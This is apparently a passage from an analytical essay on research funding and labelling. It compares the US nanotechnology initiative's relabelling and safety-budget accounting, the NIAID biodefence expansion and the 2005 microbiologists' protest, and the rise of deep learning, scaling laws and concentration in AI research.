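In the law that put the initiative on a permanent footing in 2003, Congress asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The council's committee had no trouble saying that this was feasible, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple sensors. Its weakness is that it can't correct mistakes. Suppose each part has a one in 10,000 chance of ending up in the wrong place, and a single error ruins the product. With *n* parts, the chance of success is

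(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If each part independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that every part is correct is about 90 per cent for 1,000 parts, but about one in 22,000 for 100,000 parts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by removing bad components during assembly.

The committee therefore also considered whether manufacturing systems could build complicated products with molecular precision, which was much closer to Drexler's question. It found that his calculations used accepted science, but that many of the key steps had not been demonstrated. It said the speed, error rate and energy efficiency of such machines "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which was also far ahead of anything engineers could build. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental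 demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

This recommendation is the best reason to call molecular manufacturing a neglected direction. The committee took no position on whether assemblers would work, but it thought the idea deserved experiments. Around 2010, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that the government had still not funded any, and that it should, if only to find out whether Drexler was wrong.

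IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* doubted that money was the obstacle. In Britain, the physicist Philip Moriarty had obtained funding for relevant experiments, while leading American supporters continued to publish long theoretical works. The article also noted that Google and NASA were funding Singularity University, which taught people about the possible consequences of such technology. This is weak evidence, because paying for courses is very different from paying for years of laboratory work. Moriarty's case is better evidence because it shows that reviewers would support a careful experiment, although one British project is little indication of how American agencies would have treated a similar application.

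Part of the disagreement is about which research counts as work on Drexler's idea. Jones thought the initiative had no doubt paid for some of the work on chemistry with microscope tips, which had proved harder and less useful than people expected. Drexler had begun to point to structures built from DNA as the way forward, and these came out of mainstream research on self-assembly. In 2016 Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines, which are molecules with parts whose movement can be controlled. They had made these machines by chemical synthesis, and much of the work was older than the initiative. So research related to Drexler's idea continued, but mostly without his name or his goal of a machine that builds other things.

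### How much of the boom was new

The initiative had no research budget of its own. It coordinated federal agencies, which each decided what to fund and what to report as nanotechnology, so officials could relabel research as easily as scientists could. Reported spending rose from $255 million in 1999 to an estimated $604.9 million in 2002. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) put the increase for 2002 at $140 million. Some officials told the council that 25 to 30 per cent of this, or $35 million to $42 million, came from agencies reclassifying or reallocating money they already had.

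Reclassifying a grant only changes its label, whereas reallocating it can redirect some researchers and crowd out others. The officials did not say how much was reclassified and how much was reallocated, so the amount of crowding out is unknown.

Officials told a review committee that only the NSF and the NIH had new money in their requested increases for 2003. Those two agencies accounted for $24 million of a $105 million rise, so if the officials were right, more than three-quarters of that year's growth would have come from existing budgets. Their remarks are not audited figures, but they are a good reason not to treat the initiative's total as a measure of new research.

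Scientists had much the same incentive. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, says that researchers in almost every branch of science and engineering relabelled their most advanced work as "nano", though the work had little new in common. Most chemists had known nothing about nanotechnology in the 1990s, yet by 2003 chemistry was the leading "nano" science in the United States. Chemists rejected Drexler's assemblers but still alluded to his larger vision when they had to justify their own projects. Several university press offices went further and announced that their institution was leading the nanotechnology revolution, so the scientists did not have to make that claim themselves. Relabelling may have been so common because adding a word to a grant application takes almost no effort, while Myers's estimate suggests that changing topics is expensive.

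In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, Jones, who worked in the field, describes being asked what would happen if nanotechnology went out of fashion. He first thought that scientists would relabel their work again and carry on as before. On reflection, he decided that the boom had brought two lasting changes. Scientists had become used to working with people from other disciplines, and they had begun to care less about testing theories and more about making devices that did something.

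Jones and Schummer disagree about the first change, because Schummer saw no remarkable cooperation between disciplines. Jones was relying on his own experience, which may reflect the people he worked with. The second change is more convincing because the funders were asking for it. The initiative's early plans devoted $180 million in 2002 to "Grand Challenges" with practical aims, nearly as much as the $201 million for fundamental research. The successor to the Dutch programme NanoNed also had to emphasise practical uses. But Jones noticed the same preference for devices at *Nature* and *Science*, so the label may have been only one cause. If Jones is right, a scientist could start by relabelling a project and end up doing different work, because reviewers and editors gradually came to expect different results.

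### Counting the safety budget

The properties that made nanomaterials useful could also make them dangerous. In some animal studies, certain carbon nanotubes (tiny hollow fibres) caused lasting scarring of the lungs. Chemical regulations focused mainly on what a material was made of, but a nanomaterial's hazards could also depend on its size and shape. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had worked on workplace safety for the government, compared the problem to using the same safety rules for a knife and a frying pan because both are mostly iron.

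For fiscal 2006 the initiative reported that agencies had spent $37.7 million on research into the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology, about 3 per cent of the $1.3 billion total. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the individual projects and reported in *Accuracy of Data on Federally Funded Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2008) that 22 of the 119 were not mainly about these risks. Twenty of the 22 came from the NSF. Many of the 22 used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards. One, for example, aimed to make better water filters.

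GAO gives the misclassified money as about 20 per cent of the total in some places and about 18 per cent in others. Its project figures add up to $6.5 million out of $37 million, or just under 18 per cent. Removing the misclassified money leaves about $30.5 million and reduces the safety share from 2.9 to 2.3 per cent.

The mistake came from a change in reporting categories. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment, and many of the 22 projects had started under it. When a new system abolished the category in 2005, agencies moved the projects to the nearest heading, which was environmental, health and safety research. This inflated the safety budget, much as "safetywashing" in AI would later present general capability work as progress in safety. GAO found no sign that anyone involved in the nanotechnology reporting had meant to deceive. It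 also found the opposite error, in which agencies reported some work on measuring nanoparticles under instruments even though it was very useful for safety.

Maynard (2008), by then chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, told a House committee in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* that only about $13 million had gone to highly relevant research. He had started from a separate list of 246 projects in the initiative's new safety strategy, which put the total at $68 million, rather than from the $37.7 million figure.

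| Count for 2006 | Projects | Money | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative's annual budget report | 119 in GAO's sample | $37.7 million | Mainly about risk, as each agency judged it |
| GAO's audit of that figure | 97 | $30.5 million | Mainly about risk, as GAO judged it |
| Initiative's safety strategy | 246 | $68 million | Any relevance to safety |
| Maynard, same list | 62 | $12.8 million | Specifically and explicitly about risk |
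| Maynard, same list, looser test | not stated | $28.9 million | Risk research, or other work with substantial relevance to it |
| Maynard, wider inventory | not stated | $20.4 million | Specifically and explicitly about risk |

Most of the gap comes from the definitions. Maynard's strict test excluded general studies of how particles interact with cells unless their purpose was to understand harm. His looser test produced a figure close to GAO's, although the two did not count the same projects. The strategy's list was broad enough to include several centres for cancer treatment and the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which Maynard placed in his lowest category.

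The lists were also incomplete. Maynard's own inventory contained relevant projects that the government had missed, which raise his strict count to $20.4 million in the last row. More than a dozen of the projects he rated highly relevant have no sum beside them, so $12.8 million may be somewhat low. But that figure includes $948,159 for a programme on asthma near the Mexican border, presumably because it involved fine particles in the air, so even a strict count depends on judgement.

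Maynard's organisation existed to draw attention to these risks, and he was asking Congress for more money to study them. But he published his definitions and the grade he gave each project, so others could check his work. The initiative gave its $68 million figure without the sums for each project, so nobody could check it. He agreed that all 246 projects had some relevance and that the initiative was right to list them. He objected that it had presented the total without saying how relevant each project was.

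GAO's audit also shows which parts of safety research were missing. A material poses a risk only if it can do harm and people come into contact with enough of it. Of the 97 projects GAO accepted, 19 studied how nanomaterials interact with cells and tissues. Only five focused mainly on exposure, all of them in workplaces. None was designed to measure public exposure through products or to follow the health of exposed people, though more than 500 consumer products may already have contained nanomaterials. Research on cells suited the NIH and university laboratories, while the agencies with the most practical questions had the least money. Maynard pointed out that the regulators of food, drugs and consumer products had no listed budget for this research.

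### Growth after 2006

GAO's *Improved Performance Information Needed for Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2012) reports that the safety budget reached $90 million in 2010, nearly 5 per cent of the initiative's $1.9 billion total. Adjusted for inflation, it had doubled in four years. Over the same period, the initiative's total budget grew by less than half.

GAO's second audit again found that 18 per cent of the projects, 43 out of 236, were not clearly about risk. GAO had asked for better reporting guidance in 2008, but by February 2012 the White House had not issued any. The NSF said it had been reporting projects with "some relevance" to safety. Because the proportion of doubtful projects was the same in both years, relabelling can't explain most of the growth. Funding for the projects GAO accepted as risk research rose from $30.5 million to $76 million, or from about 2.3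 to 4 per cent of the initiative's funding. This comparison is approximate because GAO audited five agencies the first time and seven the second. Two regulators, which the initiative's reports had left out before 2009, also account for about $6 million of the 2010 total.

Safety research therefore fared better in the nanotechnology initiative than in the breeder programme, where Milton Shaw had taken money from it to meet a deadline. Nobody in the initiative did that, perhaps partly because its supporters remembered the public backlash against genetically modified food. In 2003 Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice, warned Congress that nanotechnology could go from "wow" to "yuck" in the same way. But each agency controlled its own budget, so nobody could move money across the initiative towards safety. Maynard wanted a coordinator with the power to do so, and at least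 10 per cent of the total budget for safety.

A fixed percentage is easy to check but a poor guide to how much research is needed, which depends on how many materials are in use, how people are exposed to them and how expensive they are to test. Maynard had a better basis for another figure, a minimum of $50 million a year for urgent questions, which he calculated from a list of short-term research needs. The government's 2011 safety strategy contained no adequate estimate of this kind. GAO recommended that the White House science office estimate what the research would cost, and the office neither agreed nor disagreed.

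## Biodefence and the microbiologists' protest, 2001 to 2010

Biodefence, the effort to protect people against biological weapons, brought mostly new money, whereas much of the growth in nanotechnology came from relabelling. The scientists who objected to biodefence complained that it crowded out other research. In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several journalists, causing 22 cases of the disease and five deaths (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). The Bush administration and Congress responded with a large programme to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Most of the NIH's share went to one of its institutes, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

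In fiscal 2003 "biodefence" became a designated budget category at NIAID, with about $1.5 billion, including $371 million for buildings. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, points out that AIDS research had taken more than 20 years to reach a comparable sum. The budget history below, from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), excludes the money for buildings and NIAID's contributions to an international fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

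| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence ($ million) | NIAID, everything else ($ million) | NIH outside biodefence ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 17,771 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 20,460 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 22,802 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 25,003 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 26,243 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 26,728 |

By 2005 biodefence made up 39 per cent of the institute's budget, about twice the virus programme's share of the National Cancer Institute's budget in 1971.

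The biodefence label covered more than anthrax and smallpox. NIAID's priority lists had over 50 organisms, including influenza, *Salmonella*, drug-resistant tuberculosis and the virus that causes SARS. Before 2003 the institute paid for work on anthrax and plague from its general microbiology funds, and it then moved many of these studies into the new category. Some of the growth was relabelling, but most of it can't have been, because the institute's total budget more than doubled between 2001 and 2005. The label was still broad a decade later, when Sell and Watson (2013) calculated that 88 per cent of the civilian biodefence budget proposed for 2014 was for programmes that also had other purposes.

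### The letter

On 4 March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of the NIH, with 758 signatures. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organised it. The signatories had all received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology (the study of fungi), or had served on the panels that awarded them. They called the new priorities a misdirection and "a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research". Ebright described the letter as a vote of no confidence. According to Ross (2007), in *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities*, he said that a majority of the 1,143 scientists whom the NIH funded in these fields had signed.

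Ebright had used the NIH's public database of funded projects to count the grants that NIAID awarded before and after the change in policy. He compared the five fiscal years from 1996 to 2000 with the four years and four months from the start of fiscal 2001 to January 2005. The analysis relied on four of the NIH's standing review panels, two groups of which specialised in bacteria, fungi and microbial genetics. A "model" microorganism is one that biologists study to learn how microbes work in general, often because it is harmless and easy to grow.

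| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microorganisms | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The signatories published only the totals. NIAID objected that the second period was eight months shorter, so the last column shows each total divided by the length of its period. The objection is fair, but the shorter period accounts for less than half of either fall.

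According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, Bonnie Bassler, a Princeton microbiologist who signed the petition, compared the five deaths from anthrax with the huge number of deaths each year from malaria, cholera and other infections. This is a strong argument about public health in an ordinary year, but it does not settle how much to spend on preventing a rare attack that could kill far more people than the 2001 attacks did.

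In one of their three recommendations, the signatories asked the NIH to widen its definition of biodefence to include basic research on microbes. They did not ask it to abandon biodefence. Even the programme's critics thought the surest way to get money for their work was to have it labelled biodefence.

### NIAID's reply

NIAID mainly answered that nobody had taken the money from microbiologists. The administration had already decided to spend it on biodefence, and had only to choose whether the NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would get it. Without the programme, the NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, argued that other departments would have spent the money on similar work without the NIH's scientists or its usual review system.

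The institute also said that Ebright had missed many relevant grants. Four panels had reviewed only a portion of NIAID's grants on bacterial physiology, and the number of panels handling such applications had grown from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004. If applications had moved to the new panels, a count based on the original four would show a fall even if the NIH was funding as much of this research as before. The database was also a poor tool for classifying grants. For example, more project summaries contained the word "plague" than described projects on the plague bacterium.

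NIAID then gave its own figures for research project grants in all subjects outside biodefence. It supported 3,168 in 2000 and 3,478 in 2003. The number was on course to fall to 3,280 in 2005, 6 per cent below 2003, but spending on these grants rose by 9 per cent over the same period, from $1,483 million to $1,622 million. The average grant cost 16 per cent more, so the institute could afford fewer.

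### Additional money or diverted money

NIAID's figures show why a fall in the number of grants does not by itself prove crowding out. The number can fall because each grant costs more, different panels review the applications, or researchers stop applying.

A better test is to estimate how other research would have fared without the programme. The rest of the NIH offers a rough comparison, since most of its institutes received little biodefence money. Between 2000 and 2005, budgets outside biodefence grew by 52 per cent at NIAID and by 50 per cent across the NIH. If the programme had taken a lot of money from NIAID's other work, funding for that work should have grown more slowly than the NIH's, but it grew at about the same rate.

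This is good evidence against large-scale diversion, but it has two weaknesses. Congress was completing a plan to double the NIH's budget at the time. If it counted biodefence towards that target, it may have given the NIH's other research less than it otherwise would have, and a comparison within the agency would not show this. The comparison also combines all of NIAID's other work, although the microbiologists were complaining about a small part of it, so growth in AIDS research could have hidden a decline in bacterial genetics.

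NIAID did not properly address this second possibility in its reply. It listed large increases between 2000 and 2004, such as 105 per cent for tuberculosis and 63 per cent for staphylococci and enterococci, but acknowledged that biodefence funds had paid for some of the work listed. All its examples were diseases or the microbes that cause them. The largest fall in Ebright's count was in model microorganisms, and NIAID published no separate figure for these.

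NIAID and Ebright also seem to have counted different things. NIAID reported only 845 successful applications in 2004, so the 3,376 grants it counted outside biodefence that year won't all have been new. Its annual totals must include grants from earlier years that were still running, whereas Ebright counted awards. New awards can drop sharply for a year or two before the number of running grants changes much, so both sets of figures could be broadly right.

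Settling the dispute would require counting applications, new awards and dollars for research on model microorganisms across all NIH panels, over periods of equal length. The same counts would be needed for a similar field that biodefence hardly affected, such as yeast or fly genetics. If applications held steady but their success rate fell further than in the comparison field, that would be evidence of crowding out. If applications fell and the same researchers now held biodefence grants, that would be redirection. NIAID reported success rates for 2004 of 25.9 per cent for biodefence and 23.5 per cent for everything else. The small gap suggests that biodefence applicants were not much more likely to succeed that year, but without the rates for earlier years it cannot show whether other applicants' chances had got worse.

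The effective number of topics would have been no help here. By that measure, the field became more varied during the years when its members complained most about losing support. If the letter's three categories are treated as the whole field, the number rises from 2.1 to 2.9, because biodefence grew from almost nothing into a third large topic.

In one clear case, biodefence took money from other research. The White House budget office told NIAID to pay for developing and buying a new anthrax vaccine. Fauci agreed on condition that the institute received an extra $250 million, but Congress removed the money and left the instruction in place. Birmingham reports that NIAID then found $233 million over two years, with half of the first year's share coming from AIDS and other research outside biodefence, so the diverted sum was less than $117 million. To raise the money, the institute shortened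 the grants it funded in 2003 by six months, including those of biodefence researchers, among them a team working on anthrax. The diverted sum was small beside the $1.5 billion that arrived the same year, but NIAID's claim in 2005 that the programme "did not and will not divert resources" was too strong.

A programme can also crowd out other fields by drawing away their researchers, and the institute hardly disputed that biodefence was doing this. Asked whether researchers were leaving other fields, it replied that they were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease and that scientists always move towards new opportunities. Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* opens with Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist in Wisconsin who studied how bacteria sense oxygen. Funding for that work was growing scarce, and she was wondering whether to follow others into biodefence. Carol Gross,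 a signatory who studied *E. coli*, told UCSF, her university, that she had kept her own grants but that many excellent scientists had not, and that young people were finding it very difficult to start. These are individual accounts from people with a stake in the outcome.

A second letter suggests that the shortage was real but its cause was disputed. In March 2005, 77 scientists in the NIH's own laboratories also complained that the agency was neglecting basic research. Miller notes in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that they avoided blaming biodefence. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters. Ebright said in 2007 that no substantive change in policy or funding seemed to have followed.

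### What the money bought

The new money attracted people. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on handling dangerous microbes. The numbers of papers and authors, and the rate at which new authors arrived, all indicated that the field was growing. More institutions were collaborating, and the work did not become concentrated in a few of them.

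But each paper cost much more. Morse reports that the number of papers per million dollars of American research funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. Dias and colleagues also tracked *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules did not cover, and found a fall from 26 to 17. The cost of a paper therefore rose nearly sixfold for anthrax, more than doubled for Ebola and rose by half for *Klebsiella*. If *Klebsiella* shows what would have happened anyway, something specific to the regulated microbes made anthrax papers almost four times as expensive and Ebola papers one and a half times as expensive.

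The rules were probably part of the reason, since they required background checks, security plans and inspections. Morse, who was not a neutral judge because he had helped to design the first version of the rules in the 1990s, argues that they cannot be the only reason. The fall for *Klebsiella* supports him, since the rules can't explain it. The speed of the spending is another likely cause, because new laboratories and newly trained staff cost money years before they produce results. A programme meant to deliver vaccines also should not be judged on papers alone.

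Some of the money may also have gone to the wrong people. NIAID rejected an application from Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of only two researchers in the United States known to have worked on a protein from the real smallpox virus before September 2001. One case proves little about the review system. Alfred Sommer, a public health dean, predicted in 2003 that the money would attract many people who would contribute little and leave, along with a few who would make a career of it. Dias and colleagues later found that turnover increased among authors working on the regulated microbes but not among those working on *Klebsiella*.

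### More laboratories, hardly any more inspectors

In the nuclear and nanotechnology programmes, safety research competed with the main work for money. Biodefence was itself a safety programme, but it required many more people to handle the microbes it was meant to protect against. NIAID paid for 13 regional and two national high-containment laboratories at universities, and other agencies and the states built their own.

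The usual measure is the number of laboratories at biosafety level 3, which handle microbes that can cause serious or lethal infections, often through the air. Level 4, the highest, is for exotic agents such as Ebola. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives figures for sites registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates work on a list of dangerous agents.

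| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories at these institutions | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved to handle listed agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget of the CDC's oversight division | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories per inspector rose from 17 to 49. This probably exaggerates the extra burden, because an institution may register either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. Institutions per inspector rose only from six to nine, and the number of approved people grew by a quarter while the number of laboratories more than tripled. Even so, the regulator had more to inspect and less money for inspections, and GAO found no evaluation of how this had affected the quality of oversight.

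Nobody knew the full number of laboratories, because the law regulated possession of listed agents, not laboratories. A level 3 laboratory that worked only on West Nile virus, which was not on the list, did not have to register. GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories, and all 12 said no. No agency was responsible for estimating the combined risk either. Each agency had built what it thought its mission required, and more than seven years after the attacks GAO could find no assessment of how many laboratories the country needed. In Britain, new high-containment laboratories had to notify a single regulator before starting work.

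GAO did not show that accidents had become more common. The experts it consulted said that most incidents had no serious consequences, and that many probably went unreported for that reason. Its most troubling example was the original attack. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that the sole culprit was a scientist who had worked for 28 years at the Army's institute for biodefence research. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the allegation. If the allegation was correct, the attack that led to the programme came from the kind of laboratory that the programme then made more common.

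Congress had tightened the rules on access after 2001, but prevention received very little of the money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for more prevention, calculated that preventive activities had received less than 2 per cent of all federal spending related to biological weapons since 2001. GAO's recommendation that one body should assess the country's need for laboratories had little effect. In 2014 the auditors were still calling for a national strategy, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. That July the CDC stopped shipping its most hazardous biological materials, after a mistaken shipment of bird flu and incidents in its laboratories that may have exposed staff to anthrax.

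## Deep learning, scaling and AGI, 2004 to 2026

While American microbiologists were asking the NIH to count their work as biodefence, the label "neural networks" was putting reviewers off. Interest in neural networks had revived in the late 1980s but then faded, and most machine learning researchers now preferred statistical methods that were easier to analyse. Yann LeCun, who had kept working on neural networks, recalled that he and his colleagues could not get their papers published. Many machine learning researchers also avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and emphasised how rigorous their statistics were, according to a report on the future of AI research by AAAI, the field's main scientific society (AAAI, 2025).

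In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a programme on neural networks, mostly with public money. It cost about $10 million over ten years, as much as NIAID spent on biodefence every two or three days in 2005. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) gives the institute's own account. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed to study how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton ran the programme for its first ten years, and LeCun was an early member. In 2005 it held a week-long summer school for 28 people.

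CIFAR has an interest in promoting this story, and Hinton had also received money from Canada's main science funding council. But LeCun and Bengio both gave the programme much of the credit for holding the group together when hardly anyone else would fund the work.

The group also renamed neural networks "deep learning", which Hinton has described as a deliberate rebranding. MIT News likewise calls it a new name for an approach that has gone in and out of fashion for more than 70 years. "Deep" refers to the number of layers between input and output. The researchers changed the name to protect an unpopular line of work, whereas the scientists who had put "nano" in their grant applications a few years earlier did so to benefit from a popular one.

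### The 2012 result and the hardware lottery

The neglect ended in 2012 with an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that missed the right answer for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

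AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that can recognise a shape in a new position, which Rosenblatt's perceptron could not do. Its first layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches the grid, so a grid that responds to a vertical edge will respond to one anywhere. The second layer does the same with the first layer's results and can detect corners and textures. Later layers can detect wheels or faces. Back-propagation sets the weights in every layer.

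Little of this was new. LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. By 2012, however, researchers had far more labelled pictures and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games. Training a neural network consists mostly of a vast number of similar multiplications, and a GPU can do thousands at once.

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of luck a "hardware lottery". An idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whatever its merits. Japan's Fifth Generation project had been unlucky in a similar way when cheap ordinary processors made its special machines for logic programming pointless. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, add that winning is self-reinforcing. Once deep learning had won, investors paid for more data and more suitable hardware,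 which made new neural networks easier to build and put alternatives at a greater disadvantage.

Luck is only part of the explanation. The price of computation fell throughout this period, so a method that gave better results with more computation was likely to benefit eventually.

Many established researchers were slow to change direction. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tracked 5,359 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each later year, they scored how closely each person's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before 2013, this score had no clear relationship with citations. Afterwards, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year. Researchers who were already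 successful, or who worked in established teams, changed the least.

Many people understandably stayed put, since the penalty was only two percentile points and staying still produced more papers. Newcomers seem to have contributed more to the change in the field. In Klinger and colleagues' collection of AI papers, which ends in August 2020, 94 per cent date from after 2012 and 60 per cent from after 2018. Newcomers could also publish at a deep learning conference that LeCun, Bengio and others had founded in 2013. Within a few years it was one of the three most influential conferences in machine learning, and its topics were spreading to the two older ones.

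Neural network researchers then took over the older slogan, "artificial intelligence", as well. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) point out in *Neurons spike back* that deep learning had its successes "under the umbrella term" of artificial intelligence, although the symbolic researchers who had long defined that term used to mock and ostracise neural networks.

### Three promises

The promise of "deep learning" was that a machine could find useful features in raw data by itself. Before 2012, engineers working on images or speech spent much of their time designing these features by hand, and each subject needed its own experts. With deep learning, a student who had learned to train networks on photographs could move to speech or translation and use much the same software. Deep learning was a standardised package like the one Fujimura found in cancer research, and large companies gave away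 the software that made it easy to copy.

"Scaling" promised something more specific, that the same kind of network would keep improving as it got bigger. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan trained language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, over a very wide range of sizes. When neither data nor computing time was the bottleneck, the error score *L* followed

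*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076,

where *N* is the number of weights and *N*₀ is a constant. Making a model ten times as large multiplies the error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a 16 per cent reduction. Halving the error takes a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

These costs are steep, but the improvement was predictable, and investors will pay for predictability. A laboratory could train several small models, extrapolate from the results, and tell a sponsor roughly how well a much larger one would perform. Few researchers in any field can offer such a forecast. But people could still draw the wrong conclusions from the law. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Its model with 70 billion weights outperformed an earlier model with 280 billion, though training both took about the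 same amount of computing.

"AGI" set a goal that no experiment could show to be the wrong one. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". A company that promises this can ask for far more money than its current products would justify. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI to help it build AGI, and much of the money went on computing.

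Most universities could not compete with companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift of AI research to industry in *Science* in 2023. According to the summary in Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), they found that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates went straight into industry, and that companies had produced all ten of the largest models.

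Houssard's own study covers about 9,250 papers that came with code. All-academic teams still wrote most of the literature, but mixed teams of academic and company researchers chose questions similar to those companies chose, and were more successful. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by the largest technology companies have a similar advantage and are more insular. Industry's influence is therefore larger than its share of papers, although mixed teams may do well partly because companies choose to work with strong academics.

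### Has AI research narrowed?

The best-known measurement comes from Klinger and colleagues, who posted their study in 2020 and revised it in 2022. They started with 1.84 million articles on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They identified terms that were unusually common in about 89,000 articles from four AI categories, then searched for the same terms elsewhere on the site. An algorithm grouped words that tend to appear together into 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 of these as too general or too hard to interpret.

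They measured diversity in three ways. One was balance, or how evenly the papers are spread over the topics, which is the same idea as the effective number of topics. Another, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao–Stirling index combines the two:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two topics, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is small if they often occur in the same papers. A field split equally between two topics has an effective number of topics of 2, however far apart they are, but its *D* increases with the distance. If both topics are kinds of image recognition with a distance of 0.1, *D* is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If they are image recognition and theorem proving, with a distance of 0.9, *D* is 0.45.

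Balance and the Rao–Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure levelled off earlier in most versions. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result, which is a plateau with hints of a decline. The pattern mostly held when Klinger and colleagues changed the definition of AI, the topic algorithm and the number of papers from each year.

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that companies' research was narrower than other institutions' on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations and hardware for deep learning, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics. A comparison of 188 individual organisations from 2018 to 2020, which adjusts for how much each one published, gives much weaker evidence. Being a company was usually associated with lower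 diversity, but only 5 of the 18 estimates are clearly different from zero. Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft.

Companies took part in fewer than a fifth of the papers, so they can't have narrowed the field much directly, but they may have done so by influencing others. Papers with a company author averaged 26 citations, against 14 for the rest, and 60 per cent of the company papers also had a university author. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether working with companies changed what academics studied.

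Later studies agree that research has become more concentrated, but differ on when this began. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality between the topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues say this is consistent with the earlier finding of narrowing, but Klinger and colleagues found that diversity increased in the years just after 2012.

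The different sources could explain this. arXiv had few AI papers before 2012, and if vision and language researchers started using it later than others, their arrival would have made AI look more diverse even if the field itself had not changed. Taking an equal number of papers from each year does not correct for this. The journals and conferences that Zhou and colleagues used are probably the better guide to the whole field in those years, though their data also stop before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

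Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences in the years since then. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 did, so the share rose from less than 4 per cent to 19 per cent in three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 to 2,101 over the same period.

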